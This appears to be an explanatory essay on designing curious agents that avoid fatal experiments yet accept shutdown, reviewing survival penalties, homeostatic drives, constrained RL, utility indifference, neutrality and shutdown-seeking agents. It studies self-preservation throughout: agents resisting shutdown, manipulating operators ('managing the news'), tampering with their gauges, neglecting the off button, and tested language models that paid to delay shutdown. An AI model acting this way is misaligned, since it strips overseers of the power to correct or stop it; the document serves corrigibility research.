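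*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. Some theories are reckless, meaning they recommend risking great gains at very long odds for an enormous prize. An agent without a cap is reckless because it would swap 10 certain bits for a one-in-a-million chance of 11 million.

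Other theories are timid and recommend passing up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Suppose one experiment teaches 100 bits with a 1% risk of death, and another teaches a billion bits with a 1.001% risk. An agent whose utility is capped at 100 bits values the two discoveries equally, so it chooses the first because it is slightly safer. The remaining theories allow an agent to prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Such an agent can get into the same kind of trouble as the traveller who keeps buying tickets.

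For a designer who mainly wants to keep the agent alive, timidity seems the least bad of these, because it only makes the agent miss some discoveries, while a reckless agent may die for a prize that almost certainly doesn't exist.

### Counting only knowledge that lasts

Designers can also change what the agent values, which spares them from having to guess the right penalty. Suppose the agent gets credit for a bit only if it still holds that bit a year after learning it. Even the heaviest known black hole would destroy the agent long before the year was up, so falling in would be worth nothing to it, however many bits it would learn.

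The design is much weaker against gambles. If an extra experiment would teach the agent F bits but has a probability p of killing it at once, the agent accepts when (1 − p) × (F + 10) exceeds 10. At a 1% chance of death, F only has to exceed 0.1 bits, a third of what the agent with a penalty of 20 requires. At a 99% chance, the agent still accepts if F exceeds 990 bits.

This matters because an agent is rarely certain that an experiment will kill it. It might think it has some chance of getting out of the black hole because its physics could be wrong. If the prize is 30 bits, it goes in once it puts its chance of survival above 25%.

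The waiting period also has to be longer than the experiment takes to kill the agent. If a dose of radiation kills the agent after 13 months and the waiting period is shorter than that, the agent gets full credit for whatever it learned from the experiment.

The designers also have to define what counts as the agent knowing something. If a program checks whether the result is in a certain memory file, the agent can copy its readings to a durable archive and then die in a laboratory explosion. If the program instead tests whether something can answer questions about the result, the agent could leave behind a simple machine that only answers them.

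Another approach is to multiply the agent's information gain by 1 if it is alive and by 0 if it is dead. The result depends on when the designers check whether it is alive. If they check at the end of every step, the agent loses only what it learns in the step that kills it. Suppose the 30 bits inside the black hole arrive in ten equal steps, and the agent dies in the tenth. The first nine steps are worth 27 bits, so the agent still enters the black hole.

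The designers could instead check only once, a century from now, and multiply everything the agent has learned by the result. The agent would behave like the one that values how much it will know at a later date. It would refuse certain death before that date but still accept some risk of dying, and it would have no reason to survive afterwards.

If the utility function required the agent to stay alive forever, an agent certain to die someday would score 0 whatever it did and have no reason to prefer one action to another. Multiplying the score by 0 when the agent is dead also backfires if scores are negative, as they are under the square utility function, because 0 is then the best score available.

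### Homeostatic drives

Animals protect themselves partly by responding to needs such as hunger and cold. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal that has a preferred level, or setpoint, for each internal variable, such as temperature or blood glucose. Its drive is the distance between its internal state and the setpoints, and its reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

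r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here H is the internal state, K is the change the outcome causes, and D is the drive. A meal that rewards a hungry animal can punish a full one by pushing its glucose too high.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the setpoints. The proof requires a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, total reward depends only on the first and last internal states, so an animal could come close to death and recover without reducing its total reward.

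A designer could treat curiosity as one of these needs. Suppose the agent needs 1 bit a year, and learning too much is as bad as learning too little. It stays out of the black hole because 30 bits would overshoot the setpoint by 29. It would also turn down a harmless lecture that taught it the same 30 bits. And if unmet need builds up from year to year, an agent that has learned nothing for 30 years is 30 bits short, so entering the black hole would meet its need exactly.

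Alternatively, the agent could keep its ordinary desire for information and have separate drives to maintain its battery, temperature and structure. Keramati and Gutkin's simulations suggest how such an agent could learn to avoid lethal conditions without experiencing them. Their simulated agent starts 30 units from its setpoint and moves one unit at a time, at first in random directions. It is unlikely to take many steps away from the setpoint in a row, and each one brings a small punishment that makes the next less likely.

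In a run of a million trials, the agent never got more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. These agents would all have survived if the lethal level were 70, but at least one would have died if it were 60.

This kind of learning works only if danger increases gradually and the agent can feel it. Near a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the growing strain could make the agent turn back before it reached the horizon, beyond which it could not escape. At a supermassive black hole, all its readings could be normal as it crossed the horizon. The drives therefore protect the agent better from the smaller hole, but the larger one is more attractive to a curious agent because it allows more time for observation.

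Homeostatic reward can fail to deter an agent from sudden death, even when the agent foresees it. An agent at its setpoints earns no reward for staying there, because it has no deviation to reduce. If it dies before its sensors register any damage, it loses no homeostatic reward. If the sensors do register the damage, the agent is punished, but this is only another finite penalty that a large enough discovery can outweigh.

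In Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating, very tasty food earns a fixed extra reward, and the simulated animal keeps eating past its setpoint. A reward for information, added to an agent's drive to stay intact, could override that drive in much the same way.

The drives also respond to what the agent senses, which may differ from its actual state. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. An agent that could tamper with its gauges could satisfy its drives perfectly while its battery ran down.

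### Giving survival absolute priority

All the designs so far allow enough information to compensate for some risk of death. Designers could instead rank survival above information, so that the agent considers what it would learn only when two options are equally safe. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties.

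Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that this ranking breaks the fourth of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, continuity. Suppose the agent prefers surviving with a discovery to surviving without one, and considers death infinitely bad. If the discovery comes with any chance of death, the agent prefers to survive without it. If the chance is zero, it prefers the discovery. Continuity requires some probability of death at which the agent is indifferent between the two options, and for this agent there is none.

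A single number can't represent such preferences, but the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a list of numbers can, if the other conditions hold. In the version Shakerinava and colleagues derive, a safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and an unsafe one has (−1, 0). The agent calculates the expected value of each number and compares options by the first, using the second only to break ties. The black hole has a lower first number, so the agent refuses it whatever it would learn.

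It also refuses a billion bits of information if another option is safer by one part in a trillion. Two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so information would hardly ever affect the choice, and the agent would behave like the survival agent. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexical priority suits only goals that can't be traded off against each other, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

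Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that the difficulty affects every theory with absolute priorities. Suppose such a theory forbids causing death for a lesser good. If the ban covers any action with a non-zero chance of causing death, it forbids almost everything. If it covers only actions that are certain to cause death, it almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain.

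A threshold between these extremes leads to a different problem. If the agent may take any risk below 1%, it may run either of two experiments that each carry a 0.6% risk, whether or not it runs the other. But running both carries a risk of about 1.2%, which is above the threshold.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends absolute priorities and argues that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. One possible fix is to let the agent ignore extremely small risks, but these can add up. If it ignores risks of one in a billion and takes one every second, it has about a 96% chance of dying within a century.

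Lexical priority has a mathematical advantage. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that an agent that uses it has a best policy that works from every starting state and never requires it to choose at random. But the proof requires discounting every number in the list, including the one for safety. An agent that discounted safety by a factor of 0.9 per year would choose certain death in 200 years over a one-in-a-billion chance of death today, because the later death would count for less.

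### Limiting the chance of death

Many researchers who study safe exploration use a constrained decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected reward but must keep its expected total cost below a limit. If death has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected total cost is the probability of death. A designer can then limit that probability to, say, 1%.

The limit on the risk of death has to cover the agent's whole life. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk in each experiment has a 63% chance of dying over 1,000 experiments. To keep its lifetime risk to 1%, it can take a risk of only about 0.001% in each of them.

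A lifetime limit still doesn't rule out the black hole, because the agent can choose at random. It can roll a hundred-sided die and go in only if it rolls a 1. Its chance of dying is then exactly 1%, and the plan is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 30 = 10.2 bits, slightly more than staying out.

*ProSh* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the cost limit is 0.5 and the best policy takes each of two actions half the time. A system that blocked the costly action would miss this solution, which *ProSh* treats as a drawback of blocking. For a fatal experiment, missing it looks more like an advantage, because the designers wanted an agent that wouldn't die for a discovery, and an agent that chooses at random sometimes would.

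A simple solution is to check each action just before the agent takes it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes such a check, with a limit that depends on how much of the budget and how much time remain. If the agent has a budget of 1% and 1,000 experiments to go, the limit might be about 0.001%, and entering the black hole would exceed it whatever the die shows.

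Discounting future deaths creates another loophole. If the penalty for dying in year t is 0.9ᵗ, then the penalty for certain death in year 44 is less than 0.01. An agent whose discounted penalty is limited to 0.01 could wait until then and enter the black hole, knowing it would die.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates how much discounting can weaken a limit on the probability of ever becoming unsafe. For a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps, its constraint adds 0.99999 to a total for each unsafe step, subtracts 0.00001 for each safe one, and requires the expected total to be no more than 0. Without discounting, this guarantees that the chance of ever being unsafe is at most 1%. With discounting, the chance can exceed 1%, but for a fixed number of steps the excess shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Designers can remove the excess by tightening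 the constraint, which makes the agent more cautious.

Other researchers object to limits on average cost because many safe runs can offset a rare disaster. *SteinGate* (2026) can give extra weight to runs with very high costs, while *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost the agent reaches during a run. These methods are useful for a robot that can suffer different amounts of damage, but they add little if death is the only cost, because each run then has a cost of 0 or 1 and the average is already the probability of dying.

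*SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that most earlier work allows some unsafe behaviour, such as a total cost of 25 in a standard set of tests, and sets the limit at zero instead. But if every available action carries some risk, no policy can meet a limit of zero. Even a lifetime limit of 1% is impossible for an agent with a 5% yearly risk of dying from other causes. Designers could count only the risk that the agent's choices add, but they would then have to decide what its risk would otherwise have been.

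The agent must also stay within the limit while it is still learning what is dangerous. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) explains that an agent can perform badly at first and improve later, but must be safe in every episode. *SHAPO* (2026) therefore makes the agent pessimistic about whatever it is unsure of. This pessimism would help with a black hole, because the agent would assume the worst about the inside, but a knowledge-seeking agent has the most to learn where it is most unsure.

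*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, because risk-averse agents tend to explore too little and sometimes never reach their goal. Its agent explores using a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the cost, and gives the cost more weight whenever it exceeds the limit. This is reasonable if the agent can survive its mistakes, but an agent that used a low estimate of the danger inside a black hole might discover its error only by dying.

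### Requiring a way back

An agent could avoid anything it can't undo, instead of estimating the risk of death directly. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) require that the agent, if recalled at any time, could return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. They don't require certainty, because some unlikely sequence of events could nearly always break the machine.

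The agent needs a single plan for returning that would work often enough across all the worlds it considers possible. Suppose it can enter a room and knows that one of two doors leads back, but not which one. Moldovan and Abbeel consider the room unsafe because the agent can't rely on finding the way back. Computing whether an agent has a plan that meets their requirement is extremely hard in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check.

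Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover exploring a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. They measured how much the rover learned by how far the entropy of its map fell.

| Required chance of being able to return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
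| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck. Even the strictest of the three requirements more than doubled what the rover learned, which suggests that a safe agent can still be curious. But the rover learned most when it took a fairly large risk, so a knowledge-seeking agent that could choose its own requirement would probably not choose 98%. These results come from one map, and the best requirement could be different elsewhere.

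The requirement works well at the black hole, because no plan can bring the agent back from beyond the horizon and the agent doesn't have to know what would happen to it inside. The die roll could be a problem here too, since a plan with a 2% chance of entering still leaves a 98% chance of return. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm avoids this because the agent takes the safest action in the plan when the best plan involves choosing at random. They made this change because random plans sometimes led to aimless wandering.

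The allowance can add up, however, because the agent makes a new plan after every step. If it used a 2% allowance 50 times, it would have a 64% chance of ending up unable to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) is stricter and lets the agent enter a new place only if it has a route back to places it already knows are safe, and every point on that route is safe.

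The requirement also forbids some harmless losses. Suppose the agent could move to another planet where it would safely learn 5 bits a year but could never come home. It would have to refuse, even though moving would raise its continuation value from 10 bits to 50. It might also have to refuse to dissolve a rock sample or break the seal on a box. Read literally, the requirement would forbid learning, since the agent could return to its earlier state only by forgetting what it had learned. The designers therefore have to list which parts of the home state matter.

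If the requirement covers only the agent's location, the agent could satisfy it by coming home from a radioactive crater with a fatal dose. If the agent must also be in working order when it arrives, it could meet the requirement and break down a week later.

### Recognising death

All these designs need a way to distinguish a living agent from a dead one. Cohen and colleagues mention two simple definitions of destruction. The first is that all the agent's future rewards are 0, so an agent could stay "alive" by arranging for a machine to give it a tiny reward once a year. The second is that the agent's future observations and rewards no longer depend on its actions, so a program that could only switch a lamp on and off in front of a camera would count as alive.

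Copies make it even harder to define a penalty for the agent's destruction. If the designers don't count a copy as survival, the penalty may discourage the agent from sacrificing itself even when it would lose nothing it cares about. If they do count a copy, the agent can send the original into the black hole without penalty.

Cohen and colleagues also give a more flexible definition. An agent is destroyed if there is a more than 90% chance that a particular person, after reading its whole history, would say it seems to have been destroyed. This shows that a precise definition exists in principle, which is all their theorem needs. This definition would be harder to use in a utility function, because the agent would need an accurate model of that person. The agent might also find histories that would fool the person into thinking it was still alive.

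A utility function can avoid some of these tricks if it depends on what the agent believes about the world rather than what it observes. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that utility functions of this kind prevent an agent from deluding itself. Such a function could count the agent as alive only if the agent's model of the world contains a working machine running the agent's program. The agent would then gain nothing by tampering with its gauges, because its model would include the tampering. But an agent like AIXI, which doesn't represent itself as part of the world, couldn't apply this test.

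The designers must also decide at what point an action counts as fatal. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) labels sequences of states "safe" or "unsafe" because some dangers don't show up in any single state. A car's average speed, for example, depends on a whole stretch of driving. An agent at the horizon of a supermassive black hole could still be labeled "safe" based on its condition at that moment, so the label would have to cover the rest of the fall for the agent to be warned in time.

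### The designs compared

| Design | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty or survival bonus | Certain death for a discovery worth less than the price | The agent keeps taking small risks, and a large enough discovery outweighs any price |
| Capped discoveries, with a penalty equal to the cap | Certain death for any discovery | The agent still gambles, and it ignores the difference between a large discovery and an enormous one |
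| Credit only for knowledge it still holds a year later | Experiments certain to kill within the year | The agent accepts near-certain death for a large enough prize, and slow deaths escape the test |
| Information multiplied by being alive | Experiments certain to kill before a single final check | Checks at every step miss what the agent learns before the last one, and after a final check it has no reason to survive |
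| Homeostatic drives | Dangers that build up gradually | Sudden death costs the agent little or nothing, and it can falsify its gauges |
| Absolute priority for survival | Every avoidable risk that the agent recognises | A one-in-a-trillion difference in risk outweighs any discovery |
| Lifetime limit on the probability of death | Small risks that add up to a large one | The agent can enter the black hole on a die roll, and in a dangerous world no policy may meet the limit |
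| Required chance of returning home | Most one-way trips, including the black hole | The agent refuses harmless changes it can't undo, and it may return home and then die |

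## Would an agent that values survival resist being switched off?

A survival term that keeps an agent out of a black hole can also make the agent harder to switch off. The agent from the last section learns 1 bit a year and has a discount factor of 0.9, so it loses 10 bits of continuation value if its operators switch it off for good. If its utility function also subtracts 20 for death and counts shutdown as death, it loses 30.

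Suppose there is a 10% chance that the operators will switch the agent off today, and the agent can remove that chance by neglecting its research for a while. It would give up at most one year of research without the penalty, and more than three years with it.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when this means giving up something they value. He points out that patience makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no death penalty, the agent above would give up about ten years of research to remove the same 10% chance.

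*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under Thornley's conditions, the agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to do better switched on, and will cause it to be pressed if it expects to do better switched off. Researchers have tried two ways of removing the agent's reason to interfere, which are to make the two outcomes worth exactly the same to it or to give it no preference between them.

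### Making shutdown worth as much as continuing

Stuart Armstrong proposed the first approach, utility indifference, in 2010. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed utility functions of this kind. The agent has one utility function for its normal work, U_N, and another for its behaviour after someone presses the button, U_S, which rewards shutting down. *Human Control* (2023) describes the extra ingredient as a carefully tuned compensatory reward. In its basic form, the agent receives this amount if someone presses the button:

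payment = E(U_N | not pressed) − E(U_S | pressed)

E stands for the value the agent expects. If the agent is switched off, its utility function adds a correction that makes being off worth as much as continuing. For the agent that learns 1 bit a year, continuing is worth 10 and being off is worth 0, so the correction is 10. If its utility function also subtracts 20 for shutdown, the correction rises to 30. In both cases, the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button.

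A fixed reward for being switched off wouldn't work for long. If the agent ran out of safe research and its continuation value fell to 4, a reward of 10 would make it prefer being switched off. If it discovered a richer field of research, the same reward would be too small. The formula avoids this by using the agent's current estimates, but it has other faults.

The best-known problem with compensating an agent for being switched off is that the agent can "manage the news". Suppose the compensation equals the expected value of continuing, given that nobody presses the button. The agent will learn tomorrow whether a new site offers 20 bits of discoveries or none, and it thinks the two equally likely. If the pressing has nothing to do with the news, the agent expects 10 bits. If it can arrange for someone to press the button only when the news is bad, the button stays unpressed only when the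 site offers 20 bits, so the compensation rises to 20. The agent then receives 20 bits after good news and compensation worth 20 after bad news, so it has made itself better off without learning anything more.

Designers could instead calculate the compensation when the button is pressed, since the agent already knows the news by then. After bad news the compensation would be 0, so the agent would gain nothing from the arrangement. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that compensation based on what the agent expects once it has reached the button doesn't necessarily remove its incentive to stay away. If the operators can press the button only when the agent visits their office, and each visit takes a year away from its research, the agent expects 9 bits if it goes and 10 if it doesn't.

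An indifferent agent also plans as if nobody will ever switch it off. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the operators will switch it off at the end of this year. The agent can do its usual research or spend the year building an instrument that would double its research yield afterwards. An ordinary agent values the research at 1.09 bits and the instrument at 0.18, so it does the research. Because its utility function compensates it for whatever it would lose in a shutdown, an indifferent agent values them at 10 and 18 bits, so it builds the instrument even though it will almost certainly never use it.

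For the same reason, the agent won't maintain the button. If maintaining the receiver loses the agent 0.1 bits a year, it does better to let the receiver fail. It also has no reason to ensure that any helpers it builds will obey a shutdown order. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that Soares and colleagues proved their designs don't meet this last requirement and concluded that the problem remained wide open.

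Indifference does have one advantage at the black hole. A 20% yearly chance of shutdown, like any other risk of death, makes an ordinary agent more willing to die for a discovery, lowering its threshold from 10 bits to 3.6. An indifferent agent's threshold stays at 10 bits because the agent doesn't count shutdown as a loss.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) calls balancing the two outcomes nearly impossible and proposes abandoning the attempt. Its agent prefers to stay on but has duties not to interfere with the button and to comply when someone presses it. The agent would still have a motive to find loopholes in those duties, as the paper acknowledges. If the duties allow no exceptions, they also share a problem with giving survival absolute priority, because almost anything the agent does could slightly change the chance that someone presses the button.

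### Having no preference about when

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, takes the second approach and proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, measured up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers a five-year life in which it learns 5 bits to a five-year life in which it learns 3. It has no preference between either of these and a ten-year life in which it learns 10. When offered a direct choice between lives of different lengths, it picks at random.

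Thornley's agent chooses at random between a shorter and a longer life, and would still do so if the shorter life offered one extra bit of information. An agent that valued the two lives equally would choose the shorter one every time once it offered the extra bit. Thornley's agent therefore breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that an agent must be able to compare any two gambles. No single utility function describes all its preferences, so Thornley uses a separate one for each length of life.

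In practice the agent rarely chooses between fixed lengths, because almost anything it does leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley's argument for these cases uses an analogy. If a spinning wheel will decide which flavour of ice cream you get, and you have no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference among lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

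The table shows his example of an agent that wants only paperclips. If the agent resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to get the longer life.

| Choice | If shut down after one step | If shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

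An agent that maximises its expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of time it might run. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip in both cases.

The argument depends on resistance taking time or energy that the agent could have used to make paperclips. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, but he admits some exceptions, such as an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the shutdown button.

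A neutral agent can still be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent earns $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and a further $100 if it is still on at the next step. Its operators are 99% likely to switch it off if it steals and 1% likely if it works. Working has an expected total of $100 and stealing only $3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is switched off. Thornley replies that the operators can then switch it off and retrain it to care about not stealing, which is a good answer if they notice in time and the harm can be undone.

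Thornley concedes that neutral agents can also manage the news. In his example, an arrangement made before a coin toss raises the agent's expected earnings in the longer of two lives from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves those in the shorter life unchanged. The agent does not make the arrangement if it costs $1. Thornley expects such arrangements will usually be costly or easy to spot. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction about future agents and not part of the proof.

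### Tests of neutrality

Cullen, Garland and colleagues tested the proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). They trained agents to collect coins in small grids and fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices. The reward for a given lifespan shrinks each time the agent chooses it again, so the agent gets the most reward by varying its lifespan and collecting as many coins as it can within each one.

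The language models learned this almost perfectly. On new prompts of the same type, both chose the longer life about half the time and nearly always picked the better option for the length they chose. The grid agents were less neutral, but they collected 11% to 18% more of the available coins in new grids than agents with an ordinary reward.

A harder test used 500 prompts in which a model could accept a lower score for each length to make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so raised its expected score, as in the paperclip example.

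| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% → 30% | 59% → 0.6% |
| Llama | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The effect carried over to gambles, which is encouraging because the models had trained only on choices between definite lengths. But a neutral agent would never give something up to influence shutdown, and Qwen still did so with a probability of 30%. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when this would have raised its score for every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. In an earlier version with a smaller Llama model, training reduced how often the model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

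### Would a neutral agent be careless about dying?

An agent that doesn't care how long it lives would have no reason to avoid a fatal experiment if "length" meant the time until the agent stops working for any reason. It would then ignore the black hole's effect on its life expectancy and enter for anything above 1 bit, like the "ignorant" agent that assumes it will carry on as before.

Thornley avoids this by defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. An agent destroyed in an accident hasn't been shut down in this sense, so its life can be as long as an intact agent's. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot knows it will be shut down at step 5. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of collecting 4 units of utility or being wrecked and collecting none, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it collects 3. The robot waits, because both choices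 lead to lives of the same length and waiting is worth more.

A neutral agent can therefore protect itself from accidents, but neutrality doesn't stop it from dying for a discovery. If no shutdown signal is coming, a neutral agent choosing between 30 bits inside the black hole and 10 bits outside still goes in. To prevent this, the agent also needs a survival term, and Thornley's definition lets designers apply one to destruction without applying it to shutdown.

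The definition of length needs care in the black hole case. If a signal counts only when a working agent receives it, then an agent that enters the black hole and gets a signal in year five must have survived, so entering appears to bring 30 bits and no penalty. An ordinary agent would dismiss this because survival is so unlikely, but a neutral agent ignores how its choice affects the probability of each length. Designers could avoid the problem by measuring length up to the moment the operators send the signal, even if no working agent is left to receive it. Thornley's road example seems to work this way, since the wrecked robot still counts as shut down at step 5.

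### Agents that want to be switched off

Martin and colleagues showed that an agent with only negative rewards prefers death, and they suggest using this preference as a tripwire, a safeguard that stops an agent once it becomes too capable. An agent that receives −1 a year would give up as much to be switched off as the original agent would to stay on. It would keep working until it was capable enough to destroy itself, and would then do so instead of improving itself further.

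Other tripwires require designers to specify exactly what the agent must not do, and a clever agent might find a way around the rule. This one needs no such rule, because the agent wants to trigger it. Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. Designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be a significant problem.

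Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, describe a related approach in which the agent's only terminal goal is to be shut down. They call it "beneficial goal misalignment" because it deliberately gives the agent a goal that humans don't share. They argue that reinforcement learning could instil this goal, and that the approach avoids some of the dangerous instrumental goals Omohundro and Bostrom described and would reveal when an agent had acquired dangerous abilities.

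Soares and colleagues objected that an agent that wants to be switched off would manipulate people into doing it. If its operators refuse, behaving badly may be the quickest way to change their minds. Goldstein and Robinson think their proposal can overcome this. Operators could remove much of the incentive by switching the agent off whenever it asks, but then it could ask on its first day, and they would get little work out of it.

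Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives the agent useful work as a second goal, to pursue only if it can't achieve shutdown. Its designers would make the off switch hard enough to reach that only an agent with worrying abilities could do so. Alternatively, they could promise to switch it off once it had done a reasonable job. He raises several objections to his own proposal:

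- The agent might choose a harmful way of shutting down, or create other powerful systems to make sure that it stays off.
- It might delay its shutdown while it makes large changes to the world to improve its chances of success.
- People might come to depend on it for years before it finally works out how to switch itself off.
- Each time it succeeds, its operators might restart it with a switch that is harder to reach, until the safeguard no longer protects them.

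Conitzer also worries that a capable agent might come to care about something else, such as its own survival or learning about the world, and he doesn't claim to have solved these problems.

Whether the agent flies into the black hole depends on the exact wording of its goal. If it wants its existence to end by any means, it flies in even if it will learn nothing. An agent that wants its operators to use the off switch stays out, because the black hole would destroy it before they could. It has the same kind of instrumental reason to survive as a chess robot that wants to win games.

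### A penalty for fatal experiments only

Designers who want an agent to avoid fatal experiments but accept shutdown could penalise only death by experiment. Suppose they subtract 20 if an experiment kills the agent and nothing if its operators switch it off. Shutdown then leaves the agent 10 worse off instead of 30. This removes the extra resistance that the survival term created, but the agent still has a reason to resist.

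The agent must also be able to tell the two kinds of ending apart, which can be difficult. If the operators order it into the black hole, its death is both an experiment and the result of an order. If the exemption covers any order, the agent gains 30 bits with no penalty, so it has a reason to persuade the operators to give that order. The exemption should therefore cover only the off switch. It also shouldn't apply if the agent presses the switch itself, because the agent could then start a slow but fatal experiment and switch itself off before the experiment destroys it, to avoid the penalty.

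Even then, the agent may benefit from a well-timed shutdown order. Suppose an experiment immediately teaches it 25 bits but exposes it to radiation that will kill it a year later. The penalty reduces the experiment's value to 5 bits, so the agent prefers its safe research, worth 10. If the operators switch it off before the radiation kills it, it avoids the penalty and keeps the full 25. Ignoring the delay, it will run the experiment if it thinks they are more than 25% likely to switch it off in time. It doesn't need to deceive anyone, since operators might well switch off a badly damaged machine.

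If the penalty also covers accidental deaths, it creates another incentive, because an agent in a dangerous place can avoid the penalty by being switched off first. The table compares an ordered shutdown with carrying on, using the same discount factor of 0.9.

| Situation | Value of carrying on | Value of an ordered shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe laboratory | 10 | 0 |
| Laboratory with a 10% yearly risk of a fatal accident | −4.2 | 0 |
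| Agent already dying from an experiment, with nothing left to learn | about −20 | 0 |

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) distinguishes between blocking a shutdown, causing one and deferring to a human. The combined design gives the agent a reason to block shutdown in a safe laboratory and to cause it in a dangerous one. The agent prefers shutdown once the yearly risk of an accident exceeds 5.6%. If the penalty excludes accidents, the agent gains from experiments whose dangers look accidental.

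Utility indifference could remove both incentives. If pressing the button gives the agent utility equal to the value of carrying on, an ordered shutdown is worth 10 in the first row of the table, −4.2 in the second and about −20 in the third. The irradiated agent can then no longer escape its penalty by being switched off. But it would still neglect the button and have the other faults of an indifferent agent.

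Neutrality can also stop the agent from running the radiation experiment. Suppose the operators are 5% likely to switch the agent off at the end of the year if it does safe research, and 50% likely if it runs the experiment. An ordinary agent values the experiment at 25 − 0.5 × 20 = 15 bits and safe research at about 9.6, so it runs the experiment. A neutral agent ignores its effect on the chance of shutdown. If its designers set it to treat that chance as 5%, it values the experiment at 25 − 0.95 × 20 = 6 bits, so it chooses safe research. If they set it to 20%, it values the experiment at 9 bits and safe research at 8.2, so it runs the experiment.
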